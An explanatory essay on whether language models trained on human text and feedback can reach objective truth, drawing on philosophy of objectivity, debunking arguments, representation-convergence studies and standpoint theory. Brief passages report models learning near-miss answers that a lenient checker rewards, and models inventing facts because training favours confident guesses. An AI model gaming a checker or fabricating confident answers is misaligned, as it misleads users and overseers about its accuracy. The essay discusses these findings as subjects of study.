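# Can an AI trained on human knowledge reach objective truth? Standpoint, inherited error and blind spots

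## The question, and the human channels a model learns through

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its output fits the examples it receives. Most of those examples come from people, who write books and web pages, rate models' answers, and set and mark problems. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way can reach objective truth, meaning how things are regardless of what anyone believes. Some hold that it can only repeat what humanity already believes, mistakes included. Others think it can combine or check human material in ways that lead it to truths its sources missed or denied.

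David Silver, a computer scientist known for the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, illustrated the pessimistic view with a thought experiment in an interview with Will Knight that WIRED published on 27 April 2026. He imagined a language model released into a world where everybody believes that the Earth is flat. The model learns from what these people write and tell it, and Silver argued that it will remain a flat-earther unless it can test its beliefs against reality. The example supports his wider case for machines that learn from their own experience, which he has made with Richard Sutton and in the lecture *The Era of Experience* (2025).

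Current models do not believe in a flat Earth. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), a user offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 new evidence that the Earth is flat, and the model replied that the evidence overwhelmingly supports a sphere. Silver's case makes this reply less reassuring, because the same training in the flat-earth world would presumably produce a model that dismissed the round Earth just as firmly, also by appeal to the evidence.

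In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Aristotle, Ptolemy and the popular textbooks all place a motionless Earth at the centre of the cosmos, and Ptolemy's calculations predict the planets' movements well. Even if the data included Copernicus, the older texts would far outnumber his work. If asked about Galileo, the model would call his view delusional. Felin and Holweg add that it could not tell Galileo's apparent delusion from a real one. The astronomer Tycho Brahe published extensively on astrology, and they expect that the model would have been more likely to endorse his horoscopes than Galileo's claim that the Earth moves.

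*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) describes a very small version of this experiment. De Bernardis trained a model with 110 million weights on general English text with the astronomy filtered out, then on astronomical works from before Copernicus. The model then completed 112 unfinished sentences, 15 times each. About 6% of the completions mentioned a moving Earth and about 2% clearly favoured a stationary or central Earth, while more than half took no stable position. Before training on the astronomical works, the model mentioned a moving Earth slightly more often, at about 8%. The general text included fairly recent books, and the filter may have let hints through. Most of the output was also only partly coherent, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a capable model would conclude.

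### Three channels

Developers train a model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full sequence for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model learned to predict text, first from up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then from smaller batches of more carefully selected text. The developers then fine-tuned it on example answers, tuned it on preferences between answers, and trained it on rewards that a program can check. For the larger model, the text-prediction stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

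**Pretraining** is the first and longest stage. People write the text, and developers choose which text to keep. The model reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It is then penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the writer actually used, which is about 0.01 for a probability of 99% and about 4.6 for 1%. Training makes small changes to the weights, repeated over trillions of tokens, that lower the average penalty.

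That calculation depends only on what people wrote about the Earth, not on the Earth itself. Suppose that in some corpus, the body of text a model learns from, nine in ten sentences on the Earth's shape call it flat and one in ten calls it round, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which is coming. A model that puts 90% on "flat" receives an average penalty of about 0.33, the lowest possible. A model that puts 90% on "round" receives about 2.08, so training will push it towards the first model's predictions. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, concludes more generally that likelihood is neither sufficient nor necessary for truth. A lie that enough people repeat becomes probable text, while true but rare events, such as a particular person's lottery win, remain improbable text. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a related philosophical argument that training on text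 alone does not make truth the standard by which a model's internal states count as correct, even if most of the text happens to be true. For truth to become the standard, someone would have to select the text for its truth.

**Training on human feedback** uses judgements instead of texts. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks which is better. In one of the collections behind *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the marks run from −3, where the first answer is much better, to 3, where the second is. Developers use such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to raise its scores. This rewards whatever the reward model expects people to prefer, so correctness counts only as far as raters can recognise it. Another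 *Nemotron-Cascade* collection asks annotators to grade correctness, along with helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but the grade still records an annotator's opinion. People can also contribute less to the data than the term "human feedback" suggests. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs of answers and made some of those pairs by having a stronger model write deliberately bad answers.

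With a **checkable reward**, a program scores the model's work, so the score doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. As Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, the program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, runs its code against tests, or passes its proof to a proof checker. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. In the most common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that beat the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6. The model learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts pass or all eight fail.

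People still choose the problems, write the keys and tests, and decide what the checker will accept. They do not have to supply the route to the answer, so a model can earn the reward with a solution that nobody has written down. The reward depends on passing the check, and a check can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, were wrong. Even Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. People have to judge whether that statement captures the intended problem.

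Tasks such as open-ended writing have no answer key, so they use a mix of ratings and checks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this method. Each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, and a second language model decides whether the answer meets each one. The researchers test such a judge by comparing its verdicts with a better judge's, and they note that agreement between the two does not establish that either is correct.

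### The sceptical argument

Silver's case and the story about Galileo rest on a general argument:

1. Everything a language model learns from arrives through people.
2. People distort the world systematically, in ways that their writings and their judgements share.
3. A learner cannot correct a distortion that is present in all its evidence.
4. So, on the matters that the distortion affects, the model cannot reach objective truth.

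Premise 1 has a weak and a strong reading, depending on what "through people" means. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, drawn from web crawls, licensed collections, printed books, software code, conversations that users agreed to share, preference data and text that other models wrote. On the weak reading, the premise is true of nearly all this material, because a person had some hand in it, if only by pointing a camera or publishing a file. But that leaves open whether the photographer's beliefs affected what the camera recorded. The sceptic needs the strong reading, on which human belief or attention shapes the content of everything a model receives, including photographs, the output of programs and the verdicts of a proof checker as well as essays. This must also be true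 of machine-written text, and there the claim is easiest to defend if the models that wrote the text learned only from people themselves.

Premise 2 requires shared error, a mistake that most or all sources make in the same direction. Frequent error is not enough, because if some writers overestimate a city's population and others underestimate it, a reader of all of them may come close to the right figure. The shared error must also be present in both writing and rating. If raters knew better than writers, human feedback could correct errors learned in pretraining, and if writers knew better, pretraining might correct errors from feedback.

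Premise 3 depends on the word "all". Even if every page of a corpus describes the Earth as flat, the corpus may still contain sailing distances and shadow lengths that fit only a round Earth. The distortion therefore has to affect every record from which someone could work out the truth, as well as the sentences that state the false belief. Lopez-Paz takes an example of such evidence from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Newton's physics is strictly false, but in many domains its predictions match those of relativity so closely that no one could tell the two apart from observations there. Premise 3 also depends on how the learner treats evidence. Felin and Holweg hold that a language model has no access to truth beyond how often words occur together. If that is right, a model might fail to correct an error even when its corpus contains the evidence needed to correct it.

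The conclusion covers only matters on which the distortion is complete, and the same model could be right about everything else. It also assumes that stating a truth by luck does not count as reaching it. One completion in De Bernardis's experiment contains the clause "the whole earth moves on its axis" in the middle of a muddled passage about Saturn and the zodiac. The clause is true, but it did not reflect a stable view in the model, and a sceptic can accept any number of such accidents without giving up the conclusion.

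### Blind spots

The argument predicts that a system will have blind spots. A blind spot is a set of questions on which a system is systematically wrong or silent, and neither the system nor its usual tests detect the failure. One wrong date is not a blind spot because it is not a pattern across questions. Even a serious weakness is not a blind spot if a standard test exposes it, because people can then see it and work on it.

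Random error differs in having no pattern to learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define the two kinds of error for programs that check answers. A checker's error is random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on anything else about the answer. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to the checker. Moderate random error mostly slowed learning, and the models ended about as accurate as they would have been with a perfect checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer close to the right one, the models learned to give near misses. By about step 50 the checker was passing almost every wrong answer, so nearly every attempt earned the full reward and accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level. The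 researchers could not have detected this from the training signal. They saw it only because arithmetic let them run a perfect checker for comparison, and no such checker exists for many of the questions people care about.

A gap in a model's knowledge is not a blind spot if the model answers "I don't know", because the model has identified the gap and the user can look elsewhere. But training may make such answers less common. Lopez-Paz cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that models invent facts largely because training and tests reward confident guesses over admitting uncertainty.

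Blind spots that come from human sources fall into four kinds, depending on where the truth is lost. In the simplest kind, the sources share a falsehood. In Brahe's day, astrology appeared in the work of a leading astronomer, so a model trained on the scholarly writing of the time might repeat it as established knowledge.

Other facts are missing from text because nobody thinks to write them down. Lopez-Paz mentions a finding that most cyclists cannot sketch a bicycle accurately, although they predict very well how one will behave at a different speed, under a heavier load or in the rain. Engineers have described bicycles at length, so a model need not rely on cyclists to learn about them, but many everyday things have never been described in such detail.

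Sometimes the sources lack a concept that a true answer needs. Medieval physicians explained illness by the balance of four bodily fluids and had no concept of bacteria or viruses. De Bernardis contrasts this with the Copernican case, where astronomers already had the Sun, the planets and the idea of an orbit, and only needed to rearrange them. A model trained on medieval medicine would have to come up with a kind of thing that its sources never describe.

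Finally, a model may arrive at a truth that its judges reject. Suppose the model of 1633 worked out that the Earth moves, and educated people of the time rated its answers. They would prefer the answer with the motionless Earth, and each round of training would make the correct one rarer. Programs that check answers make a similar mistake on a small scale. Gupta and Joshi report that in one audit of 226,000 answers rejected by such programs, 38.5% were correct, and most of these had been rejected for their language, format or notation.

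## What objective truth means, and whether a belief's human origin counts against it

To say that a model has a blind spot is to assume that there is a truth it misses. Few people doubt this about the shape of the Earth. But the word "objective" often carries more than that, because it runs together four claims:

1. There is a way things are, whatever anyone believes.
2. There could be a description of it that depends on no particular point of view.
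3. A knower, human or machine, can reach such a description.
4. A knower who had reached it could tell.

Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the ones after it. The Earth would still be round even if every possible description of it relied on human concepts. A description free of any viewpoint might exist but be too hard for any mind to grasp. And a mind might hold a correct description without being able to tell it from a mistaken one.

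Silver's flat-earth model does not reach the truth. Claude defended the round Earth but raises a different worry, that it might not be able to tell if its training had misled it. Neither problem requires a description from no point of view. "The kettle is hot" is a human way of talking, but if the kettle is hot, the sentence is true whatever anyone believes. A model could therefore learn how things are without completely escaping the human point of view.

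The American philosopher Thomas Nagel later gave the more ambitious ideal its usual name in the title of his book *The View from Nowhere* (1986). In *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), Nagel treats objectivity as a method. To understand something more objectively, a person steps back from their view and forms a new one that includes the old view and its relation to the world. The old view then counts as an appearance, which the new one can correct or confirm.

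With the physical world, people first realise that things cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies. They then notice that the same things also affect other objects and exist when nobody perceives them, so their real nature need not resemble how they look. Finally, people try to describe that nature without relying on any of the senses. This description leaves out colour, smell and taste, and keeps only structure that mathematics can describe. Nagel argues that creatures with quite different senses could share this physics if they could reason and count.

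Nagel credits the British philosopher Bernard Williams with an excellent account of this idea. In *Descartes: The Project of Pure Enquiry* (1978), Williams called it the absolute conception of reality and set out a dilemma. If we describe the world in terms of our current beliefs, we seem to have only one more human picture of it. If we say merely that the world is whatever all these pictures represent, we have said nothing about it. Williams's solution still starts from human beliefs, but from those that depend least on human peculiarities. The resulting account must also explain how our other beliefs arise, which includes explaining why grass looks green to creatures with our eyes.

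Nagel argued that some facts are lost as a description becomes more objective. Even with a complete theory of a cockroach's sense of taste, we would not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it. He concluded that reality includes more than any objective description can capture, though he still thought detachment was the only way to learn what lies beyond appearances. In *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review of Nagel's later book in the London Review of Books, Williams stressed that objectivity for Nagel is a style of understanding, not a way in which some things exist. The lost facts are about what experiences are like, so their loss is no reason to doubt a description of the Earth's shape. Standpoint theorists reject the ideal of a view from nowhere. According to Kukla (2008), they hold instead that some social positions give better access to objective truths than others.

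### Could some truths be permanently out of reach?

Immanuel Kant gave the most influential argument for a permanent limit on human knowledge in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He held that space and time are forms that human minds bring to experience, and that we need concepts such as cause to experience objects at all. He concluded that we know things only as they appear to us, never as they are in themselves. Better instruments would not remove this limit, because we also experience their readings in space and time.

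If Kant is right that humans can know only appearances, a model that learns from human reports also learns only about appearances, as does every human scientist. But Kant also thought that questions within experience, such as what shape the Earth is, have right and wrong answers. His limit on knowledge therefore gives no special reason to distrust a machine that learned astronomy from people.

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn argues that particular truths may be beyond human understanding. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to any property or theory that its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp. His main candidate for humans is whatever links the brain to consciousness. We have access to consciousness only through introspection and to the brain only through observation, and he thinks no concept we could form from either would connect them. A reviewer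 of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books similarly suggests that we may be as unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics as a dog is to understand calculus.

This argument is hard to dismiss, because it would be surprising if evolution had given cognitive limits to every animal except us. However, McGinn defines closure relative to a type of mind, so a truth closed to people need not be closed to a machine that forms concepts differently. Training on human text might still leave a machine with human limits.

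Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), argued against the most extreme version of such limits, in which another mind's concepts have nothing in common with ours. To treat a creature's noises as language, we have to work out what the creature means and what it believes at the same time. We can only start by assuming it is right, by our lights, about many ordinary things. If we could translate nothing, we would have no grounds for thinking it was speaking.

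Nagel replied in his 1986 book by imagining a community whose members all have a permanent mental age of nine. If they reasoned like Davidson, they would conclude that nothing exists beyond what they could come to understand, and they would be wrong. So our inability to recognise a thought does not prove that no such thought exists. In any case, Davidson's argument leaves room for partial limits, such as those McGinn describes. For example, someone who can only count shares many concepts with someone who knows calculus, but still cannot follow the calculus.

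### When an origin undermines a belief

The sceptic about language models also needs to show that where a belief came from affects whether we should trust it. Philosophers call arguments that try to do this debunking arguments. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. He did lose, but someone who discovers that their belief comes only from the pill should stop relying on that belief until they have checked it, because the pill would have produced the same belief if Napoleon had won.

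This suggests that a belief's origin undermines it only if the process that produced the belief would have done so whether or not it was true. For example, suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a process leads people to believe such claims 90% of the time when they are true and 10% of the time when they are false. Learning that someone believes the claim through this process then raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 90%. If the process instead produces belief 90% of the time in both cases, the probability stays at 50%.

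A belief can fail this test and still be true, and a person can have other evidence for it. Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubts that facts about a belief's causes do much to undermine it on their own. Someone may be troubled to learn that they would hold a different philosophical view had they attended another university. White thinks much of this worry comes from the fact that well-informed people disagree, which the person should have taken into account anyway. Amia Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), considers the possibility that some people are lucky enough to have had an upbringing that gave them reliable ways of forming beliefs. They could then have knowledge even if they could not prove this to someone who doubted it.

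A measured constant, such as the speed of light, passes the test most clearly. In 1849 the French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau sent a beam of light between the teeth of a spinning wheel to a mirror about 8.63 kilometres away. The wheel had 720 teeth. When it turned about 12.6 times a second, the returning light hit a tooth and disappeared. At that speed a tooth took the place of a gap in 1/18,144 of a second, the time the light needed to travel about 17.26 kilometres to the mirror and back. This gives roughly 313,000 kilometres a second, within 5% of the modern figure. People designed every part of the apparatus, but if light travelled half as fast, it would have disappeared at about 6.3 turns a second.

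A language model learns the modern figure for the speed of light from textbooks, which report it from measurements. If light were slower, the measurements, the textbooks and the model's answer would all be different. The model's belief therefore depends on the speed of light, even though it came entirely through people. In Silver's imaginary world, beliefs about the Earth's shape lack this dependence, because people would write that the Earth is flat whatever its shape.

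**Arithmetic** needs a different version of the test. If 7 + 5 = 12 is true, it could not have been false, so it is hard to make sense of what people would have believed if it were. We can ask instead whether the way people learn to add gives right answers to other sums. It does, and mistakes have practical consequences. Someone who thinks that 7 and 5 make 13 will come up one short when handing out eggs. Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Morality and Mathematics: The Evolutionary Challenge* (2012), points out that this practical success depends on facts about eggs and does not establish facts about numbers as abstract objects. A debunker can therefore question a philosophical theory of what numbers are without casting doubt on the sums.

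Moral judgements are much harder to defend in this way. Most people believe that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers' children. Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), argues that natural selection would have favoured attitudes like this one because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they matched any independent moral truth. Darwin suggested that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A language model's moral answers are also shaped by raters, who reward the answers they approve of.

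Nagel thinks that people can also step back from their values, then keep some, reject others as mere appearances and add new ones. The debunker can reply that the judgements people use to make these corrections have the same evolutionary history. Morality has no test like Fizeau's disappearing light that both sides would accept. Street concludes that moral truth depends on what valuing creatures care about. If so, a human origin doesn't count against a belief about human morality, though it remains a serious problem for anyone who thinks that moral facts are independent of us.

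A sceptic who sets aside these differences and treats every belief of human origin as suspect would have to treat that principle as suspect too, because it also has a human origin.

### Agreement as a sign of truth

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, also used the speed of light as an example. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he describes investigators measuring it by different methods, such as timing the eclipses of Jupiter's moons or using Fizeau's technique. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each investigator improves the method. Peirce defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates will eventually agree on. Facts that leave no trace, such as how many birds sat on a certain roof in 1400, are a problem for this definition. But agreement can still be evidence of truth even if it doesn't define truth.

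Williams added a condition in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Agreement supports a belief when the best explanation of the agreement is that the belief represents how things are. He thought we could hope for such agreement in science but not in ethics, even if everyone came to share the same values. In Silver's flat-earth world everyone agrees, but they agree because they learned from one another.

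*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as AI models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when trained on different kinds of data, and that this shared representation reflects reality. A model represents an image or a sentence as a list of numbers, and inputs it treats as alike get similar lists. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Text and images are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models learn a statistical model of the reality that produces them.

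To test this, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

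They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together. It does best by giving two observations, a and b, a similarity of log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], plus a constant. If lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of time intervals, and both occur in 0.5%, the fraction is 0.005/0.0001, or 50, and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one piece of text, these probabilities are the same for images and text, so an image model and a text model arrive at the same similarities.

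The assumption of an exact correspondence leaves out the fact that people omit events and write down false ones, which is what worries the sceptic. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real text and images lose information, and they expect larger models to make fewer false statements only if the training data are complete and varied enough.

### How much do the models agree?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity between models rise with model size even when the models are not really more alike. Larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which increases chance resemblance. They also have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, more layers mean more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled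 the data so that captions no longer matched images, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

One measure compares the overall arrangement of representations. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close to each other, but found little evidence that the whole arrangement is alike.

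*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questioned even the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour for a photograph of a car because the collection contains nothing closer. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between images and text held steady only when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

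Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute both interpretations. Ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter and explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. The correction for chance can also remove a trend that other measures preserve. In one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues regard agreement about the whole arrangement as an open question.

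The quality of the captions also matters. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models, including newer ones, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* The correlation between a model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. The best pairs of a vision model and a language model scored a little above 0.3 for agreement, well below the score of about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

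### Do they agree because of the world?

These results support a modest form of convergence, which raises Williams's question of what explains it. Models may agree because they learned from the same material. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models and controlled how much their training had in common. Sharing more examples generally made the models' representations more similar. In another experiment, both models saw the same images of coloured shapes and digits, but the features each had to identify varied. Their representations became more similar as their tasks became more alike. The relationship was strongest when both data and tasks overlapped, as they do for the large commercial models.

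Nobody has fully separated this explanation from the influence of the world. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that today's largest models cannot have completely independent training data, but points out that vision and language models share little data directly, even when their images and text come from the same websites. This supports the hypothesis. A camera records light whatever the photographer believes, so when a model trained only on images learns the same broad categories as a model trained on text, the text has probably preserved something about the world, although people's choices of what to photograph may also have shaped those categories.

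*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from the similarity of models' representations. On a more modest reading, models converge on the structure that generates their observations, which for a language model includes people's beliefs and writing habits as well as the things they write about. Two models could also place the Earth near the Moon and far from a teacup but disagree about the Earth's shape, because the neighbour scores measure which things a model treats as alike, not what it asserts about them.

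Models' representations can even be more similar when the models are wrong. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared how 14 language models represented 800 problems, using a scale where 1 means identical structure. The average was 0.897 on problems that most of the models failed and 0.830 on those that most of them solved. The pattern held for questions about common misconceptions but reversed in mathematics, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. The scores should be treated with some caution, since untrained models with random weights scored higher than trained ones in a separate comparison.

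*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of agreement among 59 models, most of which predict the behaviour of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in their training data, the more accurate models had more similar representations, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts. On structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models had similar representations that carried little information, and their prediction errors were larger.

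## What an epistemic standpoint is, and whether a model has one

Language models learn from text, and some groups write far more of it than others. If people's place in society affects what they notice and understand, a model could inherit the blind spots of whichever groups wrote most of its corpus. Standpoint theory is the branch of philosophy that deals most directly with this possibility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, it emerged in the 1970s from Marxist feminism and feminist work in the social sciences. Marxists had argued that workers were better placed than owners to understand how a class society works. Feminist scholars such as Nancy Hartsock, Dorothy Smith and Sandra Harding made a similar argument about women, and Patricia Hill Collins made it about Black women.

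The theory begins with the claim that knowledge is situated, meaning that people's social position affects what they come to know. Cotton (2026), in *Digital Dirty Laundry*, gives the example of a chef and a server who visit rival restaurants. The chef pays attention to the taste, timing and cost of the food, while the server watches how the staff work and how the customers react. They learn different things, and neither's knowledge is more correct.

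An epistemic standpoint is a way of knowing that people achieve by reflecting critically on their social position and on how it affects what they and others believe. It differs from a perspective, which people have just by being in a certain position, such as a job. In a 1983 chapter that became a founding text of standpoint theory, Hartsock argued that the wrongs of an economic system are not obvious even to the people who suffer most from them, and that people have to organise politically and think critically about their situation to see them.

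The most controversial claim is that some positions give better access to some truths. In Hartsock's version, which *The self undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025) quotes as the core of the theory, the rulers' view of an unequal society will be "both partial and perverse". Wylie's *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003) defends a more cautious version, that people in subordinate positions may know some things better than the people above them. Wylie adds that everyone in the debate now rejects two ideas that critics often attribute to the theory: that oppression automatically gives people knowledge, and that all women share some fixed nature. Harding had already raised a problem for the second idea in 1986, when she pointed out that the outlook some theorists considered distinctive of women closely resembled one that other writers considered typical of Africans of both sexes.

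### Who notices the housework

*Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) describes one of standpoint theory's best-known cases, which comes from the Canadian sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women did most of the work of feeding, washing and nursing other people, and of cleaning the places where they lived and worked. This freed men in the ruling groups to spend their days on abstract work such as management and scholarship, including sociology. The better the women did their work, the less reason the men had to ask how it got done, and the less they noticed it as work.

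Scholars came to treat this care as part of nature. Harding mentions sociobiologists who described unselfish behaviour as natural for females and unnatural for males, and Marxists who wrote about the working class without analysing who did what at home. They missed that care was labour, that society assigned it mainly to women, and that men's paid work depended on it. A woman who spent her days on this work knew how many hours it took. A sociologist who started from her day could ask why the work fell to her and how this affected the economy, the family and the schools.

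Researchers can ask households to keep diaries and then add up the hours, and the total will be the same whether a man or a woman does the sum. The women's position made the fact easier to notice, but anyone can establish it with ordinary evidence.

This kind of advantage has limits. Wylie cites the philosopher Uma Narayan, who points out that oppression often denies people the education and information they would need to explain it. Workers in an export factory may know exactly how managers get more work out of them, but not why international investors moved the factory there from West Virginia.

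Position can also help people who never develop a standpoint. Nearly half of those who attended the first "Archaeology of Gender" conference in 1989 disavowed any affiliation with feminism. Yet researchers in this new field, most of them women, challenged sexist assumptions in almost every active area of archaeology. Wylie thinks this happened because they belonged to the first cohorts of archaeologists that were more than 20% women. The women's presence made it harder to take for granted the discipline's usual assumptions about men's and women's roles.

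### Why prefer one partial view to another?

The philosopher Louise Antony called an obvious objection to standpoint theory the "bias paradox". Standpoint theorists criticise male sociologists for having a partial view of society. But if every view is partial, the feminist view is partial too, so partiality cannot be what is wrong with the sociologists' view. In 1997 Susan Hekman made the related complaint that standpoint theorists claim research will be more objective if it starts from women's lives, but never argue for this.

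Wylie replies by separating two meanings of "objective". People usually call an inquirer objective for being neutral, but they call a claim objective for having virtues such as fitting detailed evidence, holding up in new settings, agreeing with other established knowledge and explaining a lot. Being neutral doesn't guarantee that someone's claims will have these virtues, and politically committed people can make claims that do. The old sociology was at fault because it didn't fit the evidence, since it left out a large part of the work that people do. A standpoint may bring beliefs closer to the facts, unlike a bias in the bad sense, which pulls them away.

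A critic can still ask who decides which standpoint does better, since the argument looks circular if feminists decide by feminist standards. Wylie would settle this empirically, case by case, by asking how reliable people in a given position are likely to be on a given subject, considering the evidence they encounter and the skills they need to get by. The researchers who answer that question also have social positions, so some circularity remains. But scientists have a similar problem with thermometers, which they can check only against other instruments and against theories that earlier thermometers helped establish.

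*The self undermining of feminist standpoint theory* argues that the theory lost its grounding as later versions dropped Hartsock's explanation, which traced differences in what people see to differences in the material conditions of their lives. This criticism works against any claim that rests on group identity alone, but not against the housework case, where the work itself explains why one person knew about it and another did not.

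### Does the view collapse into relativism?

Epistemic relativism is the view that standards for justified belief vary between times, places or cultures. Ashton (2020), in *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism*, defines it by three claims:

1. A belief is justified only relative to some system of standards.
2. There is, or could be, more than one such system.
3. There is no neutral way to rank the systems.

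Most standpoint theorists say they are not relativists, because they think some standpoints are better than others. Ashton thinks this answer fails. Relativists need not claim that all systems are equally good, and a consistent relativist cannot, since calling all systems equal is itself a ranking from a supposedly neutral point of view. If justification always depends on social position, then so does the justification for preferring one standpoint to another. Ashton concludes that standpoint theory is a form of relativism, though a harmless one, because people can still rank views by standards they accept.

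Ashton acknowledges that this will disappoint anyone who feels that some views are better without qualification. The philosopher Aidan McGlynn raised cases where a feminist perspective led to scientific progress, which look like improvements by any standard. Ashton replies that treating them as such would make standpoint theory inconsistent, and that a relativist can explain the progress equally well.

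Much depends on whether social position affects how people justify beliefs or only how they come up with them. Cotton illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Briana Toole. Two teaching assistants, Jack and Jane, wonder why few women take their logic course. Both know the stereotype that women are less interested in logic and have heard rumours about the lecturer's conduct towards female students. Jack concludes that women are not interested, while Jane suspects that they are avoiding the lecturer. Jane's experience makes her explanation come to mind more easily, but Jack would understand it if she told him. They could then test it together by checking whether more women enrol when someone else teaches the course.

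The two people in this example could have the same standards of evidence, so the example doesn't support Ashton's first claim. Harding often describes standpoint theory in this weaker way, as a source of problems and research agendas rather than solutions. Other standpoint theorists hold that justification itself depends on social position, and Ashton's argument is much stronger against them.

Even Ashton's relativism is about justification, not truth. Harding also insists that sexist and feminist claims about the world cannot both be right, and compares them to the claims that the Earth is flat and that it is round.

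### Objectivity without a view from nowhere

Harding thinks the usual scientific ideal of objectivity is too weak. When different people repeat an experiment, values that affect only some of their results tend to show up, because their reports differ even though they are studying the same thing. But this only works for values that differ between researchers. If nearly everyone in a field assumes that care is not work, their studies will share that assumption, and repeating them won't expose it.

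Harding calls the attempt to remove all values from science "weak objectivity", because in practice it leaves shared values in place. Her "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine their own position and background beliefs along with what they study. Nagel's inquirer also steps back to examine an earlier view, but Harding thinks a person cannot do this by private reflection. She argues that researchers need to start some of their questions from the lives of people for whom shared assumptions cause trouble.

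Kukla describes objectivity in the broadest sense as accountability to what is real. On this account, an objective inquirer must answer to the facts but need not pretend to stand outside the world. A household survey meets this requirement if its results would have differed had people worked different hours. Kukla also points out that it is at least partly an empirical question which standpoint helps most with a given inquiry, because the answer depends on how particular people are connected to what they want to know about.

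### Where a language model speaks from

Companies that build language models tend to present them as even-handed tools with no position of their own. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) describe this in *From Bias to Positionality* as the view that models speak from nowhere. Three recent papers reject that view for different reasons.

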